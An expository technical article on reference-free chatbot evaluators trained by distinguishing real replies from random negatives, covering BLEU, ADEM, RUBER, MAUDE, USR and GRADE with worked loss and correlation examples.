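# Reference-free chatbot evaluators trained with negative sampling, and how well they generalise

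## What a chatbot evaluator does and how it is itself tested

A chatbot evaluator is a program that scores a chatbot's replies. It is meant to give high scores to replies people like and low scores to replies they dislike. Developers want such a program because human raters are expensive and too slow to consult after every change to a system. Most research on evaluators concerns casual conversation, where developers can't check whether a task was completed, as they can with a bot that books restaurant tables.

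Some evaluators compare a chatbot's reply with a reference, which is a model answer that a person wrote to the same context (the turns before the reply). A reference-free evaluator, which some papers call an "unreferenced metric", uses only the context and the reply. Researchers built most of the trained reference-free evaluators between 2017 and 2024. They trained many of them without human ratings, by teaching them to tell the real next line of a dialogue from a line that does not belong there. The main argument for this approach is that two others have problems: counting the words that a reply shares with a reference, and fitting a model to human ratings.

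### Why shared words are a poor guide

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of two good replies that have no words in common. A woman asks her friend John what he wants to do tonight, and he suggests a movie. She could answer "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active" or "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" If the first reply is the reference, the second gets a BLEU score of 0.

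BLEU is a score from machine translation. For each length $n$ from 1 up to $N$ (usually 4), it takes $P_n$, the share of $n$-word sequences in the reply that also occur in the reference, and combines these shares as

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

where the weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal and $b$ is a penalty on short replies. Because of the logarithm, a single $P_n$ of zero sends the whole score to zero unless the user adds a small smoothing constant. Translators can live with this, since a sentence has only a few reasonable translations. A line of conversation has a great many reasonable answers.

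BLEU also doesn't depend on the context. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) change John's line to a question about whether she has heard of any good movies recently. The reply proposing something active no longer makes sense, but its word overlap with the reference is unchanged. The same problem affects the related scores ROUGE, which is based on the longest run of words in the same order, and METEOR, which also counts synonyms and shared word stems as matches.

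### Measuring agreement with people

To test an evaluator, researchers gather replies, ask people to rate them, and compute the correlation between ratings and scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs come to a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order matters. When there are no ties it reduces to

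$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies and $d$ is the difference between a reply's two ranks. Here are five replies to John's suggestion, with invented ratings and the invented scores of an evaluator that has a weakness for words about movies.

| Reply | Human rating | Rank | Evaluator score | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out! | 4.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
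| Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active. | 4.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine by me. | 4.0 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
| I bought a movie poster in March. | 1.8 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| The printer is out of paper. | 1.0 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/120 = 0.6$. The Pearson correlation of the same numbers is 0.51. If the printer reply is removed, the squared differences for the remaining four replies still add up to 8, and $\rho$ falls to $1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. It falls because the test has lost its one easy item, even though the evaluator is no worse. Correlations from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and adding obviously wrong replies to a set raises the correlation of any evaluator tested on it.

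These are all turn-level correlations, computed over single replies. For system-level correlation, researchers average the evaluator's scores and the human ratings over all of each chatbot's replies, then correlate the averages. This shows whether the evaluator ranks chatbots as people do. Averaging cancels a lot of error. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested the evaluator introduced in *GRADE* (2020) on 40,000 rated Twitter replies from 11 chatbots. They measured a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 at turn level, but 0.78 at system level. However, system-level correlation has only one data point per chatbot. Two of the test sets in the comparison contain just two chatbots, and since two points always lie on a straight line, every evaluator gets either 1 or −1 there.

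A low correlation with human ratings does not necessarily mean that an evaluator is bad. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that human ratings are unreliable, and that the evaluator may be measuring different qualities from those the raters are judging.

### Word overlap against human ratings

Liu and colleagues ran this test on two kinds of conversation: Twitter chat and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people solve technical computer problems. For each, they took 20 contexts with five replies apiece: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one reply from each of three chatbots, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the analysis kept the 23 who agreed reasonably well with the rest. On Twitter, the best of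 nine automatic scores was BLEU-2, which counts single words and word pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36. On Ubuntu, none of the nine correlated significantly with the ratings. Two random halves of the raters agreed with each other at about 0.95, so inconsistent ratings do not explain these results.

Even the Twitter correlation was inflated, because every utterance in the data began with a speaker marker and BLEU counted those markers as matching words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them, BLEU-2's correlation with human ratings fell to 0.07, and no word-overlap score still correlated significantly. That sample had only a hundred replies, but on their own set of 4,104 rated Twitter replies, BLEU-2's correlation was just 0.04.

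More references help somewhat. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) introduced DailyDialog++, which has five acceptable replies to each of 19,071 contexts, and used it to test a simpler task. The metrics had to distinguish acceptable replies from random lines taken from other dialogues. BLEU-2 classified 58% correctly with one reference and 69% with four. BLEU-4, the most commonly used version, rose from 51% to 54%, where chance is 50%. A reference-free evaluator in the same paper reached 88%, though it had been trained on this same task. Using more references also means someone has to write them, and a few references can't cover every sensible reply.

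### ADEM, an evaluator fitted to ratings

If the trouble is that word overlap misses what people care about, one remedy is to learn it from their ratings. Lowe and colleagues did so with ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model). A neural network, pretrained to continue Twitter conversations, turns the context, the reference and the chatbot's reply into vectors $x$, $y$ and $z$ respectively. The score is

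$$\text{score} = \frac{x^\top M z + y^\top N z - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first term measures how well the reply fits the context, and the second measures how close it is to the reference. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rescale the result to a range of 1 to 5. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to minimise the squared difference between the result and the human rating.

Collecting the ratings took two rounds of paid crowd work. Workers first wrote about 2,000 replies to Twitter conversations. Other replies came from three chatbots, two that retrieved existing tweets and one that generated text. Workers then rated the overall quality of the replies, and the researchers excluded workers who failed attention checks or agreed too little with others. Each reply got only one rating so that the budget would cover more replies. This produced 4,104 rated replies, of which 2,872 were used for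 training. The researchers dropped questions about how informative a reply was because workers agreed so little on the answers. In principle, a new domain would require repeating the whole process.

On 616 held-out replies, ADEM reached a Pearson correlation of 0.44 and a Spearman correlation of 0.43, far above any word-overlap score. A version given only the context and the reply still reached 0.36 and 0.37, an early hint that an evaluator doesn't need much of the information in the reference. ADEM's system-level Pearson correlation was 0.95, but this was calculated over only four sources of replies, one of them human.

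Lowe and colleagues also claimed that ADEM could judge chatbots absent from its training data. To test this, they left out one source of replies at a time, trained ADEM on the other three, and used it to score the replies from the missing one. The Spearman correlations were 0.19 and 0.03 for the two retrieval chatbots, 0.15 for the generative one and 0.22 for the human writers. Only the 0.19 and 0.22 are statistically significant. These results support the claim only weakly, but the test is also harder than it looks, because scoring a single source removes the easy contrast between good and bad chatbots. The paper gives no within-source figures for an ADEM trained on all four sources, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the source being new.

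### What happened when others tested ADEM

Yeh and colleagues ran ADEM on six rated test sets. Its turn-level Pearson correlation was between −0.14 and 0.06 on five of them and 0.15 on the sixth, a set of Twitter replies, the kind of text ADEM was trained on. *GRADE* calculates ADEM's correlation separately for each chatbot and reports similarly low averages of 0.13 on replies to DailyDialog contexts, 0.02 on ConvAI2 and 0.04 on EmpatheticDialogues. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because three of Yeh and colleagues' six test sets consist of the ratings collected for *GRADE*.

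By contrast, *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.34 and a Spearman correlation of 0.36 for ADEM on DailyDialog. Zhao and colleagues had 720 rated DailyDialog replies for training and very probably fitted ADEM to them, whereas Yeh and colleagues used released models wherever they could. The test set was also small, and 13 of its 90 replies were the real next lines, which an evaluator with access to the reference can easily recognise. Without those 13, the correlations dropped to 0.25 and 0.23 and were no longer statistically significant. On this evidence, ADEM can work moderately well where suitable ratings are available for training, but hardly works elsewhere.

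Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, looked at why. They altered replies and measured how ADEM's score changed, rather than computing correlations with human ratings. ADEM gave a mean score of 2.75 (standard deviation 0.34) to real Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average. Reversing the word order left the mean at 2.75, and the reversed reply scored higher than the original in 49% of cases. Repeating the context back as the reply raised the mean to 3.03. The stock line "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the real reply 87% of the time, whatever the conversation was about. The researchers also searched 470,000 tweets for the replies ADEM would score highest, and found replies with a mean ADEM score of 3.93. Human judges gave the top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

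The formula is part of the explanation. Once the context and the reference are fixed, the score is linear in the reply vector, so a reply whose vector lies between those of two good replies must score between them, however bad it is. Sai and colleagues also found that the reply vectors were crowded together, which keeps the scores in a narrow band. This is a less serious defect than the evaluator's insensitivity to word order, because correlation does not depend on how widely the scores are spread.

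### Training corpora and rated test sets

The retests involve two kinds of data that often share a name. A training corpus is a large collection of dialogues without ratings. To make a rated test set, researchers usually take contexts from the held-out part of such a corpus, have chatbots answer them, and pay people to rate the answers. "DailyDialog" can mean either the corpus of 13,118 written conversations or a test set of a few hundred rated chatbot replies.

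| Corpus | What the conversations are | Rated replies in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Written dialogues about everyday life | 1,100, in three sets |
| PersonaChat | Strangers get acquainted, each playing an assigned persona | 240 |
| ConvAI2 | PersonaChat with changed preprocessing and extra examples | 600 |
| TopicalChat | Two people discuss interesting facts supplied to them | 300 |
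| EmpatheticDialogues | One person describes an emotional situation and the other responds | 300 |
| Twitter | Public exchanges on all sorts of topics | 40,000 |
| Frames | A customer plans a trip with a person acting as the booking system | none |
| MultiWOZ | A similar set-up covering hotels, restaurants, trains and other services | none |

PersonaChat and ConvAI2 both consist of small talk, so an evaluator trained on the first and tested on the second is tested on conversations much like those it was trained on. MultiWOZ differs much more from both, because its conversations are about completing tasks.

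### Three meanings of "generalise"

Researchers say that an evaluator generalises when it works on data unlike its training data. Mehri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of difference: new domains, new reply-generating systems and new rated qualities. The domain changes when, for example, an evaluator trained on DailyDialog scores replies to EmpatheticDialogues contexts. The reply-generating system can change even within one corpus. Newer chatbots make fewer crude mistakes, so an evaluator that detected those mistakes may find none in their replies. When the rated quality changes, raters judge the same replies by a different criterion. For example, Zhao and colleagues fitted their evaluator to ratings of how appropriate replies were, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with ratings of relevance but only 0.09 with ratings of grammar.

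Real tests tend to change several of these at once. When ADEM was tested on the ratings collected for *GRADE*, the corpus was new to it, the chatbots were from a later generation, and the raters had judged coherence, whereas ADEM was trained to predict overall quality. Any of these three differences could explain its near-zero correlations. The Twitter set offers a partial check, since its chatbots were also new to ADEM but its kind of text was not. The correlation there was 0.15, which suggests that the change of corpus caused some of the drop but doesn't show how much.

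## How real and mismatched replies train a scorer

ADEM needed thousands of paid ratings. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2018) trained *RUBER* without human ratings, using a dialogue corpus's record of which reply followed which line. They collected 1,449,218 pairs of an utterance and its reply from Douban, a Chinese online forum.

RUBER (Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine) has two halves. The referenced half measures how similar the word vectors of the chatbot's reply are to those of a reference. The unreferenced half is a neural network that scores the reply from the context alone, which in RUBER is the single utterance just before the reply.

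### From a context and a reply to a score

The network first turns every word into a vector. A recurrent network then processes the context in order, updating a summary vector after each word, and a second recurrent network does the same in reverse. Concatenating the two final summaries gives the context vector $\mathbf{c}$. The reply gets a vector $\mathbf{r}$ in the same way.

Next, the network joins $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ and adds one more number, $\mathbf{c}^\top M \mathbf{r}$, where $M$ is a matrix of trained weights. ADEM measures the fit between context and reply with a term of the same form. A small feedforward network converts all this into a single number $a$, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

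$$s(c,r) = \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. To improve them, the training program takes a real pair $(c, r)$ and picks another reply $r^-$ at random from the corpus. This is a random negative. The program scores both replies in the same context and computes the triplet loss, which has its name from the three texts involved:

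$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s(c,r) + s(c,r^-)\}$$

$\Delta$ is the margin, which Tao and colleagues set to 0.05 after trying it on validation data. If the real reply outscores the negative by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and the weights stay the same. Otherwise the loss is the shortfall, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it.

### One update with numbers

In this example, the context is John's suggestion of a movie. The real reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" and the random negative is "The printer is out of paper." To keep the arithmetic short, only the last layer of the network changes, and it has two inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

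| Reply | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| Random negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.603 | 0.579 |

The real reply's score before the update is $\sigma(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1) = \sigma(0.49) = 0.620$. It leads by only 0.017, so the loss is $0.05 - 0.017 = 0.033$. Gradient descent changes the weights $w$ by

$$\eta\,\big[\,s^+(1-s^+)\,h^+ - s^-(1-s^-)\,h^-\,\big]$$

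where $\eta$ is the step size, the plus signs mark the real reply and the minus signs the negative. The factor $s(1-s)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. With $\eta = 1$, the first weight rises by $0.236 \times 0.9 - 0.239 \times 0.2 = 0.164$ and the second falls by 0.168. The new weights are 0.664 and 0.232, and the lead grows to 0.071. That is more than the margin, so this pair has no further effect unless later updates bring the two scores closer again.

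In practice, training changes every weight in the network, including those that produce the vectors. Over a million pairs, it raises the weights on inputs that tend to be high for real replies and lowers the weights on inputs that tend to be high for mismatched ones.

Tao and colleagues tested RUBER on 300 Douban samples, with replies from one retrieval chatbot and one generative chatbot. Nine volunteers rated each reply 0, 1 or 2. RUBER's unreferenced half had a Pearson correlation with the ratings of 0.43 for the retrieval chatbot and 0.41 for the generative one, against 0.22 and 0.00 for BLEU-2. Averaging the two halves raised this to 0.46 and 0.45. The average correlation between pairs of volunteers was 0.49 and 0.47, and Tao and colleagues call RUBER's correlation near-human. This comparison favours RUBER, because its scores were correlated with the average of nine people's ratings,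 which is much less noisy than any one person's.

In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) rebuilt RUBER in English on DailyDialog. The unreferenced half's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings of 300 replies. Adding the referenced half lowered the correlation to 0.22 at best, whereas on Douban it had raised the correlation.

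### The same task as classification

The alternative to the triplet loss is to treat training as a yes-or-no question: is this the real reply? The program labels real replies 1 and negatives 0, and the score is the network's probability for the label 1. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, trained their evaluator MAUDE this way. Its loss is

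$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s(c,r) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat r \sim P}\big[\log(1 - s(c,\hat r))\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is a negative and $P$ is the rule for choosing negatives. With one negative for every real reply, this is ordinary binary cross-entropy.

The paper prints the second term as $\log(-\text{score}(c,\hat r))$. This must be a slip, since the score lies between 0 and 1 and a negative number has no real logarithm. It probably comes from the negative sampling formula in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the paper behind many of the word vectors used at the time. That formula uses $\log\sigma(-x)$, where the minus sign is inside the sigmoid and $\sigma(-x)$ equals $1-\sigma(x)$.

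In the worked update, the cross-entropy loss falls from 1.40 to 1.30, while the triplet loss is already zero. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the real reply's score towards 1 and the negative's towards 0. This pushing stops because the same reply can be labelled real in one example and negative in another.

### What the ideal classifier learns

Suppose that there are $k$ random negatives for each real reply, and consider one particular reply $r$ in one particular context $c$. Let $p(r|c)$ be the probability that a person in the corpus gives this reply in this context, and $q(r)$ the probability of drawing it as a negative, which is how common the reply is in general. For every real reply in this context, $r$ appears with the label 1 on average $p(r|c)$ times and with the label 0 on average $k\,q(r)$ times. Its share of the loss is therefore

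$$-\,p(r|c)\log s \;-\; k\,q(r)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p(r|c)}{s} = \frac{k\,q(r)}{1-s} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad s = \frac{p(r|c)}{p(r|c) + k\,q(r)}$$

Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, derives the same expression for language models, with single words in place of replies. MAUDE's loss, as written, averages over the negatives instead of summing them, which corresponds to $k = 1$ regardless of the number of negatives.

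The formula is easier to interpret as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{p(r|c)}{q(r)} - \log k$$

Apart from the constant $\log k$, this measures how much more likely the reply is in this context than overall. Here are three replies to John's suggestion, again with invented probabilities. Real sentences have far lower probabilities, but only the ratio affects the score.

| Reply | $p(r \mid c)$ | $q(r)$ | Ratio | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=5$ |
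|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out! | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Fine by me. | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| The printer is out of paper. | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

"Fine by me" is the most likely of the three replies in this context, but it's nearly as likely after anything else, so it gets a middling score. More data would not raise the score. A random draw often produces "Fine by me" as a negative in contexts that it suits, and these false negatives are part of $q$. The last column shows that the number of negatives the developers chose changes the scores but not the order of the replies, so a score of 0.56 from one evaluator can't be compared with 0.56 from another.

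When the negatives are random replies from the same corpus, $\log\big(p(r|c)/q(r)\big)$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the context and the reply. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) trains a small network on top of a large language model to estimate the PMI directly. The training data are real and mismatched pairs, and the loss has the ratio itself as its optimum instead of a probability. The paper proves that the scores converge to the true PMI, given unlimited data and a language model that represents texts with the same meaning identically. On artificial data with a known PMI, its estimates had a smaller squared error than those of the other methods tested.

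The formula describes the ideal result of training, and existing evaluators fall short of it. A corpus usually contains a given context once, with one reply, so a network can only estimate $p(r|c)$ by generalising from similar contexts.

Sinha and colleagues call MAUDE's training method noise contrastive estimation, but the name is confusing. In noise contrastive estimation, as Dyer explains, the known probability $q$ enters the classifier separately, so the network only has to learn $p(r|c)$. MAUDE's network has to produce the whole classification by itself, so it learns the ratio of $p(r|c)$ to $q$. The ratio is probably the better target for an evaluator, since $p(r|c)$ alone would rank "Fine by me" above the reply about Turing.

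### Fit to the context is not quality

The ratio doesn't measure whether a reply is true, polite or interesting. "Sydney" is the wrong answer when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but people say it far more often after that question than elsewhere, so the ideal classifier gives it a high score. The same goes for an insult that people often use in reply to a certain kind of tweet.

Fluency also cancels out of the score. If a spelling mistake makes a reply a hundred times rarer, both in this context and in the corpus as a whole, $p$ and $q$ fall by the same factor and the score doesn't change. Random negatives are real utterances, on average as well written as the real replies, so writing quality doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. It does help when the negatives include replies with shuffled or missing words, which Sinha and colleagues add.

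Some experience with chatbots supports this reading. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that their chatbot's most likely reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was always "I don't know". They instead chose replies by $\log p(r|c) - \lambda \log p(r)$, which is the PMI when $\lambda = 1$. The replies became more varied, but some were ungrammatical because subtracting $\lambda \log p(r)$ penalises all common wording, not only dull replies. They had to restrict the penalty to the first few words of each reply.

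Even so, the ratio may capture some of what people like. *C-PMI* (Ren, Sidhu and colleagues, 2023) computes a related quantity from a language model's probabilities, without negatives or training. It uses this quantity to replace the scoring formula in FED, an evaluator that checks how likely a language model is to continue a conversation with comments such as "That's really interesting!" On 455 rated items, the Spearman correlation with ratings of interestingness rose from 0.33 to 0.48. The correlation with relevance ratings stayed at about 0.13, which is odd for a measure of how closely a reply is connected to its context. The formula also depends on the comments, so the result is only indirect evidence about evaluators trained on negatives.

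### The same reply in two corpora

Both probabilities in the ratio are frequencies in a particular corpus, so the same reply can be equally helpful in two corpora but score differently. Suppose that in both corpora, "Have you tried restarting it?" has a probability of 0.02 as a reply to a complaint about a frozen computer. In a technical help forum, it might make up 1% of all replies, which gives a score of $0.02/0.03 = 0.67$ with $k=1$. In a corpus of everyday conversation, it might make up only 0.01%, which gives a score of $0.02/0.0201 = 0.995$.

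The example favours the evaluator by assuming that people in both corpora react to a frozen computer in the same way. If they don't, $p(r|c)$ changes as well. A correct estimate of the ratio for PersonaChat can be a poor estimate for a travel-booking corpus, even if nothing went wrong in training.

### Replies unlike anything in training

A chatbot can produce text that no person would write, such as "I like like movie I like." If this text never occurs in the corpus, either as a real reply or as a negative, then $p$ and $q$ are both zero. Its share of the loss, $-p\log s - kq\log(1-s)$, is then zero for any score $s$, so a perfectly trained classifier could give it 0.01 or 0.99.

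This is a known limit of the method in general. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to image generators trained against a classifier, derives the ideal classifier by assuming that every point has a nonzero probability under both the real and the generated data. It warns that without this assumption, the classifier's behaviour is undefined at points that never come up in training. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of ratio estimation across the sciences, likewise describes values at such points as extrapolation.

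An evaluator still scores replies unlike those it was trained on, and these scores depend on how its network extends the patterns it has learned. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) tests this on two bell curves for which the correct ratio is known. Beyond the data, a simple neural network's estimates continued in a straight line and were badly wrong. Most sentences in a conversation don't appear word for word in the training data, but a network can handle new sentences that resemble familiar ones. Its scores become unreliable for replies that are far from both the real ones and the negatives, which weak chatbots often produce.

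### What the triplet loss leaves open

The ratio formula applies only to classification losses. The triplet loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 0.1 to both doesn't change it. Scores of 0.65 and 0.58 give a loss of zero, and so do 0.99 and 0.01. At best, then, the loss determines which reply should come first, and the size of a score has no fixed meaning.

RUBER compares the real reply and the negative in the same context, so even the ordering holds only within a context. Suppose the real reply and the negative score 0.70 and 0.60 in one conversation, and 0.40 and 0.30 in another. The loss is zero for both, yet the wrong reply in the first conversation outscores the right reply in the second. This matters because turn-level correlation is normally computed over replies to many different contexts. Using the same network to score both conversations probably keeps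 their scores from drifting far apart, but the loss does not require it.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove a related result for a smoother ranking loss, which maximises the probability of picking the real item out of a group. With enough data, this loss recovers the correct relative probabilities within each context, but it does not determine a separate constant for each context. The classification loss also determines that constant, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it. Without such a network, the classification loss can fail where the ranking loss succeeds.

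The triplet loss can rank replies wrongly even within one context. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that minimising a loss of this form, called a pairwise hinge loss, can fail to produce the best ranking even with unlimited data. To see how, suppose that a context has only three possible replies.

| Reply | $p(r \mid c)$ | $q(r)$ | Ratio | Ideal classifier, $k=1$ | Best score under the triplet loss |
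|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 0.63 | $x$ |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.56 | $x$ |
| C | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.38 | $x - 0.05$ |

Here $x$ can be any number that keeps the scores between 0 and 1. A fits the context better than B, but the triplet loss is lowest when they tie. The average loss is then 0.0410, and raising A above B by a full margin increases it to 0.0418. The higher score for A lowers the loss when A is the real reply and B the negative, but raises it by more when A is the negative and B or C is the real reply. A logistic version of the pairwise loss, which never drops to zero, does not have this defect.

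In theory, a classification loss such as cross-entropy looks better for an evaluator than a triplet loss, but the one direct comparison is inconclusive. Ghazarian and colleagues trained six versions of RUBER's unreferenced half with each loss, varying the word vectors and how they were combined. The triplet loss gave a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings in four versions. Cross-entropy did so in the other two, one of which was the best evaluator overall. With 300 rated replies, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 extends about 0.1 either way, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

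## Evaluators built on BERT, and what BLEURT adds

RUBER gave each word the same vector wherever it appeared, and its network learned everything else from the dialogue corpus. From 2019, most new evaluators started from BERT or a similar model instead. BERT is a neural network pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. It gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the text, so "film" has one vector in "a film of oil" and another in "a film about Turing". Its pretraining tasks were predicting hidden words and predicting whether the second of two passages really followed the first.

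BERT's second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, amounts to training with random negatives on books and encyclopedia articles. An evaluator built on BERT therefore starts from weights that already suit its task. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with ten times as much training data, drops next-sentence prediction, so developers who want it must add it themselves.

### Separate encoding and joint reading

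An evaluator can use BERT in two ways. It can encode the context and the reply separately and compare the two vectors, as RUBER does with its own network. Or it can feed BERT both texts as a single input, as in next-sentence prediction, and compute the score from one vector for the pair.

When BERT reads the context and reply together, it can relate every word of the reply to every word of the context. Separate encoding compresses each text into one vector before comparing them, so it may lose a detail of the context that matters only for this reply. It does take less computation, though, when there are many replies to the same context, because the program encodes the context only once.

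Four evaluators from 2019 and 2020 use BERT or a related model, and all four learn from real and mismatched replies. Ghazarian and colleagues built BERT-RUBER, a version of RUBER, and Sinha and colleagues built MAUDE. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) and *GRADE* each introduced an evaluator of the same name.

| Evaluator | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | Previous utterance and reply, plus a reference for the referenced half | Separate vectors for the two texts, which a small network compares | Probability that the reply is real, optionally combined with similarity to the reference |
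| MAUDE | All previous turns and the reply | One vector per utterance, a recurrent network over the turns, then a comparison with the reply | Probability that the reply is real |
| USR | Previous turns, a fact or persona, and the reply | Joint reading by a retrieval model, plus a language-model score | Weighted combination of five sub-scores |
| GRADE | Two previous utterances and the reply | Joint reading, plus a graph of topic words | A number from 0 to 1 |

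### BERT-RUBER and MAUDE

Ghazarian and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with older word vectors in six otherwise identical pairs of evaluators. BERT gave the higher Pearson correlation with human ratings in every pair. The best version reached a Pearson correlation of 0.55 and a Spearman correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 for RUBER's original unreferenced design. This version represents a text by keeping the largest value in each of the 768 dimensions across its word vectors, without a recurrent network. According to the researchers, BERT's vectors already contain information about the surrounding words, so a recurrent network adds little.

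The 0.55 is probably too high, because it comes from the best of twelve versions, all tested on the same 300 replies from one chatbot. Yeh and colleagues retrained BERT-RUBER on DailyDialog and measured only 0.13 on the *GRADE* test set's DailyDialog replies, which came from two other chatbots.

Adding the referenced half made BERT-RUBER worse, as it had with the older word vectors. Taking the larger of the two halves' scores lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.55 to 0.49, averaging them lowered it to 0.45, and taking the smaller to 0.05. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that differences in data or language might explain why the reference had helped on the Chinese forum Douban, but they did not test this.

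MAUDE keeps the turns of the context apart. It encodes each utterance $u_i$ with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a trained matrix $D$ shortens the vector from 768 numbers to 300:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = D\,\text{BERT}(u_i)$$

A recurrent network then runs over these vectors in both directions. The largest value in each dimension of its outputs, after one more trained matrix, gives the context vector $\mathbf{c}$. With $\mathbf{h}_r$ as the vector of the reply, the score is

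$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(f([\mathbf{h}_r,\; \mathbf{c},\; \mathbf{h}_r * \mathbf{c},\; \mathbf{h}_r - \mathbf{c}])\big)$$

where $*$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and $f$ is a small feedforward network. The product and the difference make it easier for $f$ to detect where the reply and the context agree.

MAUDE uses a recurrent network because conversations tend to follow a typical course. To check this, Sinha and colleagues plotted BERT vectors of utterances by their position in the dialogue. The positions formed clear clusters in Frames and MultiWOZ, where people book trips and services, but much less clear ones in PersonaChat and DailyDialog, which contain small talk. The case for modelling turns is therefore weaker for small talk, which MAUDE was built to score.

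Sinha and colleagues compared MAUDE with a simpler evaluator that has the same DistilBERT encoder and training method but no recurrent network over the turns. They tested both on PersonaChat conversations, each of which crowdworkers had rated as a whole on eight qualities. MAUDE's Spearman correlation with these ratings averaged 0.24 across the eight qualities and the simpler evaluator's averaged 0.23, with each ahead on four. RUBER's unreferenced half, trained on the same negatives but without any pretrained language model, averaged 0.20.

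### USR and GRADE

Mehri and Eskenazi built USR on RoBERTa, which they trained further on the dialogue corpus by having it predict hidden words. To compute the language-model score, they hide each word of the reply in turn and add up the log probabilities that this model assigns to the correct words. The score is meant to measure whether a reply is understandable and natural, which a model learns little about from random negatives.

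The retrieval model is a copy of the same network, trained further to tell real replies from random ones. One version takes as input the dialogue and the fact or persona that the reply is supposed to draw on. Another takes only the fact and the reply, to check whether the reply uses the fact. Mehri and Eskenazi also use the retrieval score to measure how interesting a reply is, since generic replies such as "Fine by me" should get middling scores.

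To combine the sub-scores, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts people's overall rating of a reply from their ratings of five qualities: understandable, natural, maintains context, interesting and uses knowledge. They then replaced the five human ratings with automatic sub-scores. USR stands for "UnSupervised and Reference free", but the weights of this regression come from human ratings. For each quality, Mehri and Eskenazi also chose the sub-score that correlated best with the ratings in the test set, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

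Combining the sub-scores helped on TopicalChat, where USR's Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.42, against 0.32 for the best single sub-score. It did not help on PersonaChat, where the retrieval model alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 and a Pearson correlation of 0.61, while the combination's were 0.47 and 0.41, respectively. The 0.48 that the paper's abstract reports for USR on PersonaChat is the retrieval model's figure.

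The language-model score had a correlation of only 0.08 on PersonaChat, compared with 0.31 on TopicalChat. One likely reason is that the PersonaChat chatbots made fewer language errors for the score to detect. Raters gave their replies about 2.6 to 2.7 out of 3 for naturalness, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 on TopicalChat.

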